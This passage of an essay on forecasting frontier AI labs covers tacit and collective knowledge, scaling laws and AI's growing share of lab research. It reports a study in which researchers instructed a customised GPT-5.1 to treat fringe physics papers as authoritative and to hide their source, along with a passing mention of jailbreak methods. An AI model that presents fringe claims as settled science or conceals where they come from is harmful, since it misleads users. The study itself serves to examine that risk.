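Somatic knowledge is probably a small part of what a frontier lab knows. Most of its staff work through text and screens, so software can already read what they look at. A loss curve is a list of numbers before anyone sees it, whereas the Glasgow physicists had no sensor for the grease on their thread. The remaining somatic knowledge is mainly the ability to recognize patterns quickly after seeing many of them, and its share shrinks whenever someone automates another check.

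Some of these skills produce predictions that a lab could write down and score. The times below are rough.

| Skill | Typical prediction | When the result is known |
|---|---|---|
| Reading loss curves | The run will recover, or will finish above its target | Hours to weeks |
| Reading samples of data | Removing these pages will improve the model | Days, after an ablation |
| Debugging | The fault is in this part of the code | Minutes to days |
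| Handling hardware | Usually none | |

Only the first is likely to interest a forecaster directly. If a lab can estimate the final loss 30 per cent of the way through a 90-day run, its staff have that estimate about nine weeks before the run ends. They still have to work out what a model with that loss will be able to do.

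## Collective knowledge and judgment that belongs to a research group

A lab may not know whether a model is good enough to release, even when its training run ends with exactly the loss the engineers predicted. Another measurement won't settle the question, because the answer depends on what the staff will accept. Collins classes such standards as collective tacit knowledge and uses bread as one of his main examples.

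### What a bread machine leaves out

In the 1980s a Japanese company tried to build a home bread-making machine. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made the story famous, and Gourlay retells it. The first prototype did not make tasty bread. A master baker couldn't tell the developers what they were missing, so one of them became his apprentice. She noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it, and this turned out to be the secret. Nonaka and Takeuchi concluded that the company had captured the baker's tacit knowledge in the machine and its manual.

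*The bread-making machine* (2007), co-written by Collins, tested this conclusion by making bread with and without a machine and comparing what people did in each case. Collins returned to the baker in an appendix to his 2010 book. One sentence can now describe the twisting movement, and a motor can repeat it. But bread varies, and someone has to judge which loaves are good enough. Large, uneven holes are a fault in a sandwich loaf but desirable in a sourdough. The machine's owner knows which she wants because she has eaten bread with other people, and she supplies this knowledge each time she decides whether to serve a loaf.

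Collins calls an action mimeomorphic if it can be done the same way each time, like a salute, and polimorphic if the right way to do it depends on the social situation, like a greeting. Twisting dough is mimeomorphic, while accepting a loaf is polimorphic. In a lab, restoring a saved copy after a processor fails is mimeomorphic, and software already does it. Deciding whether a strange result deserves a week of someone's time is polimorphic, because the answer depends on the deadline, who found the result and what the lab has recently been wrong about.

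In 2010 Collins wrote that nobody knew how to build a machine that could even mimic collective knowledge. Taber thought this too bold. He argued that if people can pick up the cues to what a situation requires, someone could in principle write the cues down and program them into a machine. Collins's claim about mimicry no longer holds, because language models have learned to greet people suitably in most written settings. They learned this without anyone writing the cues down, which neither Collins nor Taber foresaw.

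Collins argues that the standard belongs to the group because people who leave gradually lose it. His 2016 essay gives the example of an Italian restaurant abroad. A family that has just emigrated cooks as people do in Italy, but he expects the new country's tastes to take over within a generation. Something similar probably happens to people who leave a lab. An engineer who left two years ago can still read a loss curve, but she may no longer know which results would impress her old colleagues or which shortcuts they would accept. Forecasters who interview former employees should therefore ask when they left.

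### Readiness, computing power and belief

Few published accounts describe how frontier labs make these decisions. One is *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an Interconnects article by Nathan Lambert, who helped train Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It combines his own experience with off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs, so readers can't check who told him what.

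Tülu 3 shows that test scores don't settle whether a model is ready. Between mid-July and late November 2024, the team evaluated about 1,000 saved versions of its models and others, using about ten main tests. Lambert says that getting a model exactly right means retraining it many times even after it has reached its first targets. Frontier labs use hundreds of tests, and he thinks good practice for handling so many is far from established. If a lab runs 200 tests on a new model that is no better or worse than the old one, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of showing a clear difference by luck, about ten tests will show one, and the new model will look worse in about five of those. Like the baker judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal, the staff have to decide which drops are luck, which are real but tolerable and which should delay the release.

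A group has to make similar judgments about projects because its computing power is limited. *I work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs and used to be at OpenAI*, a researcher's account of the job, describes computing power as a tighter limit than hiring, and large teams as inefficient because everyone needs a share. The Tülu project had between 100 and 600 processors in use at a time. An experiment on its 70-billion-parameter model took 32 or 64 of them for two or three days. With 600 processors the team could run nine of the 64-processor experiments at once, and with 100 only one. In a frontier lab, whose biggest runs need many thousands of processors, approving one project means refusing several others, often before anyone has evidence about which would have worked.

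A forecaster who learned how a lab divides its processors among projects would learn something about both its staff's beliefs and its politics. A project may receive 10,000 processors because the researchers expect it to work or because a vice-president insisted. According to Interconnects, information about what models can do has to flow upwards from the people who train them, and labs get into trouble when directors demand results from above. Leaders sometimes order a team to follow a technical decision that its experiments don't support. These orders occasionally succeed because so many techniques work. Other projects suffer because managers let a team force its work into the main model, or include someone's work so that he can say he contributed.

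A group also develops a sense of which results to believe and which anomalies to ignore. Taber gives two examples from physics, one where this sense was right and one where it was wrong. Robert Millikan left out many of his measurements when he worked out the charge of the electron, without giving substantive reasons, and in Taber's account this brought his figure much closer to the modern one. When two chemists announced in 1989 that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, many laboratories reported the same effect and later withdrew most of the reports. Both Millikan and the cold-fusion researchers relied on an experienced sense of what a good result looks like, and an observer at the time could not have told from their confidence who was right.

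In Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), an ethnographer of scientific laboratories describes tracing how scientists make judgments in lab meetings, draft manuscripts, troubleshooting sessions and arguments about validation, many of which never reach the published account. ScienceToStartup summarises a 12-week ethnography of a team building an educational system on top of a language model, in which subject specialists did much to shape the product. Both accounts make it likely that frontier labs also settle many questions by talking, and Lambert's advice to keep the core team small and in one room suggests the same. But neither ethnographer observed a company training a frontier model, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study from inside such a lab.

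### Fluency without the ability to do the work

An outsider who can't join a lab may still learn a lot by talking to its staff. The most they could gain this way is what Collins calls interactional expertise, fluency in the language of a specialist community without the ability to do its work. People who can do the work have contributory expertise. Collins gained interactional expertise in gravitational wave physics by spending decades among the physicists, without running an experiment or writing a paper in their field.

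Collins tested his fluency with a version of the Turing test. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine other researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven were unsure and two chose Collins. In *Keeping the Collectivity in Mind?* (2008), a debate with the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Jeff Shrager, he argues more generally that a person with complete interactional expertise and no practical ability will be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Colour-blind people provide further evidence, because they can pass in such tests as people who see colour, having spent their lives among people who talk about it.

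On this view a person needs very little of a normal body to become fluent. Collins mentions a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine, who was blind and almost completely disabled but talked with verve about activities she had never experienced. The bodies of a community's members shape its language. People who sit down have a word for chairs, for example, but someone who cannot sit can still learn from them how to talk about chairs. Collins therefore thinks the main obstacle for a talking machine is that it can't grow up in a society, not that it lacks a body.

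Collins also thinks that people acquire interactional expertise only by taking part in a community's spoken life, not by reading. Language models are a difficult case for this view because they learned mostly from text, yet in 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people in five-minute written conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Passing as an ordinary person for five minutes is easier than passing as a physicist among physicists. But in 2008 Collins wrote that no machine had come close to passing even the ordinary test, and he took this as a sign that machines could not be socialised.

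Interactional expertise is useful to a forecaster because it lets him understand people who train models without training one himself. An interviewer who knows that "the run diverged" is routine and "the evals look too good" is alarming can ask the engineer who says the latter what she means. He also overcomes the problem of not knowing what to ask, which kept Western physicists from learning about the short thread in Moscow.

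Forecasters have less access to frontier labs than Collins had to gravitational-wave physicists, who let him attend their meetings for decades. Lab staff have signed agreements not to discuss the things he would most want to hear about. A forecaster who meets them at conferences and parties becomes fluent only in what they say to outsiders. The subject also changes much faster than gravitational-wave physics did, so the forecaster has to keep going back.

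Fluency also doesn't show that a forecaster can predict anything. The judges in Collins's test compared his answers with what physicists in the field would say, so the test measured agreement with the community. A forecaster who passed a similar test at an AI lab would have learned the lab's shared beliefs about the future, including any wrong ones, and might find them harder to doubt than before.

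### Language models and fringe physics

Part of a research community's judgment is knowing which papers to ignore. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that scientists acquire this knowledge through long face-to-face contact with other experts, and that it lets them reject fringe work without much deliberation. Language models have had no such contact. To show what could result, the team set out to make a model present fringe physics as settled science.

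They used viXra, an online archive of papers with "alternative" views, many of which look like ordinary scientific articles. Two physicists chose ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism. Choosing each set took about ten hours. The team uploaded each set to a customised version of GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's ordinary web page, without retraining the model. They instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that led back to viXra.

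The physicists asked the customised models and ordinary GPT-5.1 five questions about the constant and six about gravitational waves, and each physicist marked every answer out of ten for correctness. Ordinary GPT-5.1 received marks between 6 and 10, and the customised models received marks between 0 and 2. On gravitational waves, ordinary GPT-5.1 averaged 7.9 and the customised models averaged 1.4.

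Physicists don't know whether a deeper law explains the fine structure constant. The customised model answered that one does, and listed ten explanations, including the packing of spheres, knots in spacetime and the golden ratio. It treated them as support for one another, whereas a physicist would probably take ten unrelated derivations of one number as a sign that its value is easy to match. One of them gives 136.85 for the inverse of the constant, which experiments put at 137.036, an error over a million times the measurement uncertainty.

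This is good evidence that someone with little technical skill can make a fluent model mislead people. It is weaker evidence that models can't judge what to ignore, because the team had instructed the model not to ignore these papers. A physics student with the same instructions could have written similar answers. Ordinary GPT-5.1 gave the mainstream view on every question, although its training data probably included fringe physics. Collins and colleagues explain that mainstream work dominates technical writing on the internet, so a model that follows the statistical patterns in that writing will usually give the mainstream view. A fairer test would give a model ten fringe papers and ten sound ones, unlabelled, and ask it which to trust.

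The team's other trials come closer to this. They asked several models to write up an invented discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, in which a black hole of 1,000 solar masses was merging with a neutron star of ten. Only one or two noticed that the neutron star was too heavy, since the limit is about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO couldn't have detected such a pair. By a standard approximation, the waves would reach only about four cycles a second before the two objects merged, and LIGO can detect very little below ten. A physicist in the field would probably object at once. But both facts can be worked out from published physics, so stronger models may get them right. The team ran the customised models in November 2025, and OpenAI has released much more capable ones since.

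The argument is stronger inside a frontier lab, where there is often no mainstream view. If three teams disagree about whether a new training method will work on a larger model, and none has published, a language model can't find the majority view on the internet and would need access to the lab's own records and discussions. Even a genuine source may be the wrong one to rely on. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) describes a study in which 15 researchers thought aloud as they used AI tools. One participant said a reference was surely real but had no connection to the work. Seven lost confidence in a tool when its ideas or summaries were too broad.

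### Whether automation takes over the group's judgment

AI systems now do a lot of the work that a lab's staff used to do. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate for its own model. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic gives that figure for August and under 1 per cent for February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had led.

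These numbers could mean that machines have acquired the group's judgment, or that they carry out the work while people still decide what to do. Anthropic has tested something close to judgment. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher had at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude scored 51 per cent in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This is a substantial gain in five months, since research consists largely of such choices. But the researchers may have chosen worse than usual at these difficult moments, and the score depends on who decides which step was better. If the judges were experienced colleagues, the experiment measured how well Claude had learned their standard.

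The State of AI reports that Anthropic, in its account of Claude's share of the work, said choosing goals was still a substantial gap. In the same account, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with a model called Mythos Preview as without AI. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI.

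A simple calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose AI makes a share s of research work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Then research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/4)

This is less than 2 only if s is less than two-thirds. At least a third of the work must therefore go no faster, and that third takes up at least two-thirds of the time the work needs after the speed-up. The result is rough, because the staff may have overestimated their own gains and producing more is not quite the same as working faster. The slow part probably includes waiting for large experiments to finish, and it may include meetings to decide which experiments to run.

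Collins would probably say that the supervisors still hold the collective knowledge. He has long argued that when people work with machines, the people repair whatever goes wrong. A supervisor who rejects Claude's proposal because the result would not convince anyone is making such a repair, and she may do it so quickly that people credit the machine.

But a model that works in a lab, unlike one trained only on internet text, has access to the staff's messages, code reviews and experiment notes, and the staff accept some of its proposals and reject others. A newcomer learns the group's standards in much the same way. If the lab then trains the next model on these records, that model may come to apply standards that nobody has stated, as driverless taxis follow unstated rules of the road. This would be mechanisation, which Collins counts as a way of making knowledge explicit, even though no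 one could identify those standards by inspecting the model's parameters.

A change in the staff's standard would help to show how much an AI system had learned. Suppose a lab releases a model that invents references, and the embarrassment leaves its staff unwilling to accept any increase in this fault, however much the model improves at programming. Employees would pick up the new standard within days from complaints over lunch. An AI system that had learned the old one might keep recommending models that program better but invent more references, until somebody corrected it. If it detected the change from the staff's messages and adjusted its recommendations, it would be keeping up as an employee does, though the standard would still come from the staff, whose embarrassment changed it.

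The group's judgment about which results to accept could also shift to models. If one model proposes an experiment, another reviews the results and the supervisor approves the review without reading it, then the lab accepts whatever the second model accepts. Anthropic's use of its models to rate Claude's share of the work is a small step in this direction. Such a shift would help forecasters inside the lab, who could have the model judge the same 500 borderline proposals twice overnight, which they couldn't ask of a committee, and then compare its verdicts with what the lab went on to do. Outsiders would gain less, because the lab would keep that version of the model to itself.

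### Turner's objection and Collins's reply

The social theorist Stephen Turner, who wrote *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, denies that a group has any knowledge of its own for machines to take over. He develops the psychological side of his case in *Brains/Practices/Relativism*. He argues that brains learn by adjusting to the input they receive, and because no two people receive the same input, each ends up with different patterns of response. People do not acquire a shared framework from a common source. *Practice Then and Now* recalls his earlier attack on the assumption that everyone who takes part in an activity has the same tacit possessions. The philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated this kind of difference by comparing speakers of one language to bushes clipped into identical elephants, with twigs and branches that run differently inside each bush.

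Three researchers in a lab may all reject the same surprising result. One remembers a test whose questions had leaked into the training data, another thinks the gain is too large for such a small model, and the third has learned to trust the first. Turner would say that the three agree without sharing a standard.

Taber objects on similar grounds. Collins described individuals as parasites that feed on the knowledge of the collective, and Taber points out that removing all the parasites would leave no collective. Collins also compared a society to one large neural network, in which speech connects brains as nerve fibres connect cells. He regards the skull as at most an unimportant dotted line on a drawing of that network. Taber replies that brain cells exchange signals directly and constantly, whereas people exchange words now and then, and each listener has to interpret them.

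Collins's best answer is in his 2016 essay, written in reply to a different critic. His grandchildren were growing up in England and would speak English, although they had never set out to learn it and might not realise they were speaking a language. Predicting what language a child will speak requires knowing where she is growing up, not the details of her brain. Collins also doesn't need the speakers to be alike internally. Turner himself reports, in the *Introduction* (2014) to a collection of essays on the tacit, Collins's point that one thing can do another's job without working in the same way.

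Turner can accept all of this. In his account, English children end up speaking alike because the people around them correct them until they are understood. This takes many teachers, but no collective that exists apart from them. His account is simpler, but Collins's way of speaking is still convenient when a standard remains after everyone who first held it has left, as may happen in a lab that replaces most of its staff within a few years.

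The disagreement matters to anyone who interviews lab staff. If the members of a group share one standard, any established member can report it, and asking eight more adds little because they will all make the same mistakes. If each member has learned a different version, a poll is much more informative. If nine researchers each predict whether the group will approve a project, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. A forecaster could tell which is true of a group by asking several members separately about the same borderline cases. If their answers differed widely, the forecaster would also want to know who would be at the meeting where the project is decided.

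### Predicting the group's own moves

The group's shared judgment is probably most accurate about what the group itself will do, since its members will make the decisions. A researcher who knows her colleagues well can often predict which proposal they will fund, which weakness they will insist on fixing and whether they will hold back a model that fails a particular test. She may not be able to give a rule for these predictions, but a forecaster could record and score them within months.

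Such predictions don't reach far ahead. Interconnects describes the teams that train language models as working on the next model or perhaps the one after, while a separate group pursues long-term ideas. Pretraining teams have only a few big runs a year, so an improvement that misses one run has to wait for the next. If a lab starts a run every six months, someone who knows in January what went into the current run knows a good deal about the resulting model and something about its successor. She knows very little about the model the lab will train three years later, because nobody has yet argued over what should go into it.

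Her predictions can also come true for reasons unrelated to how AI works. Suppose the group regards a method as a dead end and gives it no processors. The method produces no results, and a year later everyone takes this as confirmation. The group has correctly predicted its own behaviour, but it will learn about the method only if a rival tries it. In mid-2020, someone who knew Google's research groups well might have sensed how little they wanted to build a model like GPT-3, and expected no quick copy from them. That sense of the company's priorities would have been a poor guide to how important such models would soon become.

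## How training craft becomes a formula that predicts

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of data it was trained on. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve to predict the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet. The curve describes how training works and doesn't depend on any group's plans, so a forecaster can use it without knowing anyone at a lab or being able to train a model.

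### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data.
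- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next.
- A and a determine how much loss the model's limited size adds, and how quickly that extra loss shrinks as the model grows.
- B and b do the same for the limited amount of data.

DeepMind published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, Nᵃ is about 4,868 and Dᵇ about 2,517, so

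L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,868 + 410.7/2,517 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A model would have this loss if it always gave the right token a probability of about 14 per cent.

DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the same amount of computing would achieve more in a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much data. DeepMind checked this by training such a model, Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

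The constants themselves were less reliable than this success suggests. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated them for Epoch AI, after recovering the losses of 240 models from the positions and colours of dots in one of DeepMind's graphs. They also found more precise versions of DeepMind's constants in comments that the paper's source file still contained. The three sets of constants give these results for Chinchilla:

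| Constants | E | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed in 2022 | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| DeepMind's, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Epoch AI's | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused some of the trouble. DeepMind's fitting program also stopped too early, because the team averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up. As a result, the paper gave margins of error so narrow that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them.

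The predicted losses differ by less than 3 per cent, but the predicted gains from extra data differ much more. Doubling Chinchilla's data would lower the loss by 0.029 according to the printed constants and by 0.017 according to Epoch AI's. The printed constants also imply that the best model for a given amount of computing has about 70 training tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's imply about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla and the one its two simpler methods gave.

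Later teams have tested their formulas more strictly. Marin, a project that trains models in the open, recorded a forecast of the final loss before it trained its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and learned from 600 billion tokens. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's page for one of the smaller models, the forecast came within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss. It took 300 times less computing than the run. *ArchSpace* (2026) similarly froze its constants before training larger models, and the new losses followed the curve.

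### Carrying settings and ideas to larger models

A scaling law relies on good settings for every model, and choosing them used to take a lot of hand-tuning. A learning rate that suits a small model may make a large one unstable, but *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes how developers usually can't afford to search for the best settings at full size.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced a way to tune a small model and carry its settings to a large one. Each unit in a layer adds up signals from all the units in the layer before. If an engineer makes the layers 16 times as wide, each sum has 16 times as many terms, and moving every parameter by the same amount as before changes the sum about 16 times as much. To compensate, the engineer divides the learning rate for those parameters by 16, so a rate of 0.004 in the small model becomes 0.00025 in the large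 one. The full method also rescales the random starting values and has separate rules for the first and last layers. The team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, which beat OpenAI's published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the training.

Other researchers have fitted formulas to the best settings directly. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes one called the Step Law, which gives the learning rate and batch size for any number of parameters and tokens. With such rules, a newcomer can start a large run with settings that an experienced engineer once had to choose, though she may still need the engineer later. When Marin scaled its recipe from 8 billion parameters to 32 billion, most of it transferred, but the loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps and the team had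 to fix it partway through the run.

Labs also use scaling laws to decide which new ideas to adopt. In the lab that produced the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), researchers must test every proposed change to pretraining on a ladder of models of increasing size. They then calculate the change's compute efficiency:

compute efficiency = computing the old recipe would need to reach the new loss / computing the new recipe used

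If the new recipe reaches a certain loss with 10 units of compute and the old one would need 13, the new recipe's efficiency is 1.3. The researchers check whether this ratio holds as models get larger, since a change that helps small models may do little for large ones. They periodically combine many changes, train the next-largest model, and adopt the new recipe if the result matches the projection. Researchers once had to judge by feel whether an improvement would survive at full size, but now they can use the measured ratio as evidence.

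### The tuning inside the constants

Chinchilla's formula contradicted one that OpenAI researchers had published in 2020. For ten times as much computing, the OpenAI team recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. The DeepMind team traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which engineers normally lower as a run nears its end. The OpenAI team had used the same schedule for every run and measured the losses for smaller amounts of data partway through, when the rate was still high. Those losses were worse than a shorter run would have produced with a schedule set to its length. This made enlarging the model look better than adding data, and for two years several labs trained models that were too big for their data.

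In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much a scaling law depends on tuning. They fitted one to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model with 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 16 they couldn't fit one reliably, with 64 they could see one but it extrapolated poorly, and with 256 they got an accurate law. Which parameters they counted made little difference by comparison, although researchers have argued about this for years.

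Small models are especially sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations the team tried came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. At those rates, trying four random combinations gives a 28 per cent chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73 per cent chance with the larger one. With so few tries, small models will tend to look worse than they should, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for a big model too optimistic.

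The amount of fresh data also affects the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that a model trains on each token only once, but large runs often repeat scarce text, such as good mathematics. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) tests alternative formulas for labs that are short of data. A small model trains for a shorter time and would normally use only new text, so in its experiments the Beam team gives it a smaller sample so that the text repeats, as it will for the full-size model.

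A set of constants therefore describes one recipe carried out by a skilled team. If a less careful team copies the recipe, its model will probably end with a higher loss than the formula predicts. A forecaster who borrows the constants is relying on skill he doesn't have. Lourie and colleagues add that small errors compound as the curve extends, even after thorough tuning.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

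Reinforcement learning calls for a different curve, because no model can solve more than 100 per cent of its problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 processor-hours looking for one. They kept 1,000 mathematics problems out of training, had the model answer each of them 16 times, and followed the share of right answers, R, as training went on:

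R = R₀ + (K − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ˢ)

C is the computing used so far, R₀ is the starting score and K is the ceiling the score approaches. M is the amount of computing at which the model has made half its total gain, and s sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

In their largest test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 processor-hours. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the earliest 1,500, and estimated a ceiling of 64.5 per cent, with M = 10,909 and s = 1.70. The scores from the second half followed the predicted curve closely. When they fitted the curve again to the whole run, the ceiling was 65.5 per cent. The one-point difference is within the two-point margin of error they had estimated by repeating a smaller run three times.

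The second half of the run was fairly easy to predict, however. By the fitted formula, the model had already made 93 per cent of its total gain after 50,000 hours, and would have made 98 per cent after 100,000. The remaining rise was at most three percentage points, so a forecast of no further progress would also have been close. It was harder to predict where the score would level off. The team's forecast worked because the researchers had learned which curve to use. When they fitted a power law, the kind of curve that works for pretraining, to the same 50,000 hours, the ceiling came out at 100 per cent.

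The fitted ceilings are more useful for comparing recipes. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods did better early in training but levelled off sooner. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Changing how far DAPO lets unlikely tokens gain probability also changed the ceiling. A forecaster could not have predicted these differences from a lab's planned computing alone.

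The curve doesn't help if training breaks down. A recipe based on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit. Khatri and colleagues found that runs usually became unstable once the software was cutting off 10 to 15 per cent of answers, and they advise engineers to monitor that percentage.

Later work suggests that these curves hold over a modest range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found them reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) shows that a model's pretraining loss strongly predicts its score after reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted laws to game-playing agents, which are much smaller than language models, and used them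 to choose the model size and settings for a large run. The resulting agent set a record of 54 per cent on Craftax, a difficult survival game.

### From loss to abilities

Forecasters usually care more about what a model will be able to do than about its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them. On the others it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend. The results also depended on the text used to measure the loss. For one reading test, switching that text from web pages to code reversed which of two training datasets looked better. Some of the irregularity came from comparing models whose losses were too similar. A test of yes-or-no questions showed no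 trend in one family of models, but a clearer one in another family with a wider range of losses.

Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts scores directly from training compute, without using the loss. For models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any used in the fit, the predictions were off by less than three percentage points on average. The study excluded small models that scored barely above guessing, because their results were too noisy. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), ordinary curves based on the loss were off by an average of 3.56 points across 66 tasks, while a neural network trained on other models' histories was off by 1.99. These averages are compatible with the 39 per cent, because a forecast can be off by only a few points even when a task follows no neat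 curve.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the forecasts are very sensitive to small errors in the predicted loss. They are most sensitive where a score is rising fast. Suppose a score follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 10 to 90 per cent as the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.90. A forecaster who expects a loss of 1.95 will predict a score of 50 per cent. If the loss turns out to be 1.93, an error of about 1 per cent, the score will be 71 per cent. The printed Chinchilla constants and Epoch AI's re-estimate give predicted losses that differ by nearly twice that error.

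Before scores begin to rise, there may be nothing to fit, because every small model scores zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* gets around this by giving the models part of the solution. It measures how the score depends on the size of the hint and the size of the model, then extends the pattern to a large model with no hint. This could give earlier warning of new abilities, but only on tasks for which someone has written a solution.

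Training after the main run makes the prediction harder still. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models with similar amounts of pretraining can differ widely in how well they reason or follow instructions, and estimates the score developers can realistically hope to reach. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. An insider who can predict next month's mathematics score to within a point may have little idea how the same training will affect the model's planning.

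### What a lab's private constants would add

OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave a graph and the general form of the equation, but left out the useful numbers, which were the constants and the amount of compute. These numbers are the kind of relational knowledge a forecaster can use most easily, because an employee could write them on one line and the forecaster could put them straight into a calculation.

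The results in *Meta Models* (2026) suggest that an outsider with a lab's records could forecast its training runs about as well as its staff, and that the records are harder to replace than the staff's skill at fitting curves. The paper compares forecasts of the loss for the seven largest Delphi runs. The Delphi team's forecast missed by 0.018 on average. The standard Chinchilla formula, fitted to 81 smaller runs from the same project, missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. A general-purpose prediction program that corrected the formula using each run's settings missed by only 0.009, though its designers had the advantage of working after the runs had finished.

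A lab may also have a recipe that gets more out of the same amount of computing. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the computing, for about $0.5 million. It estimates that its general advantage over such models is more than tenfold. The comparison uses losses on text that includes private code, so it doesn't show how the models would compare after further training. Magic has kept the recipe private, but a forecaster needs to know only the size of the advantage.

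If a lab's training recipe is ten times as efficient as the public ones, a forecast based on public constants would in effect count only a tenth of the lab's computing. By Epoch AI's constants, ten times as much computing at Chinchilla's scale would lower the loss by about 0.05 if the lab divided it well between model size and data. That is about three times the average error of the Delphi team's forecast. On the steep test described earlier, a model predicted to score 50 per cent would actually score about 91. Learning how efficient a lab's recipe is could therefore improve a forecast of its next model more than fitting the public curve more carefully would.

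The forecaster should also ask how far the lab's earlier predictions missed. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) shows that the usual margins of error are too narrow when researchers extend a curve well beyond their data. A lab that has predicted the losses of 20 large runs can count how many fell within its stated range, but few outsiders have enough runs to do this.

Private constants go out of date when the lab changes its recipe. To predict more than a run or two ahead, the forecaster would need to know how fast the recipe is improving. A lab with a ladder like Beam's has a record of that too. If the changes it adopted made training 1.5 times as efficient every four months, training would be about 3.4 times as efficient after a year. That pace would continue only if the staff kept finding changes that work.

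## Can researchers predict which experiment will work?

A lab's recipe keeps improving only if its staff keep finding changes that work. They have more ideas than they have the computing time to test, so they must choose which ones to try. Practitioners call the skill of choosing well "research judgment" or "taste". Each choice involves a prediction that an experiment can confirm or refute, often within days, so the prediction could be scored like any other forecast.

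### Twenty-five researchers and 45 pairs of ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether researchers could predict which of two already-tested ideas had worked better. They collected pairs of methods that conference papers had compared, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. A language model summarised each method without giving its results. The method that did better on more of the paper's tests counted as the winner.

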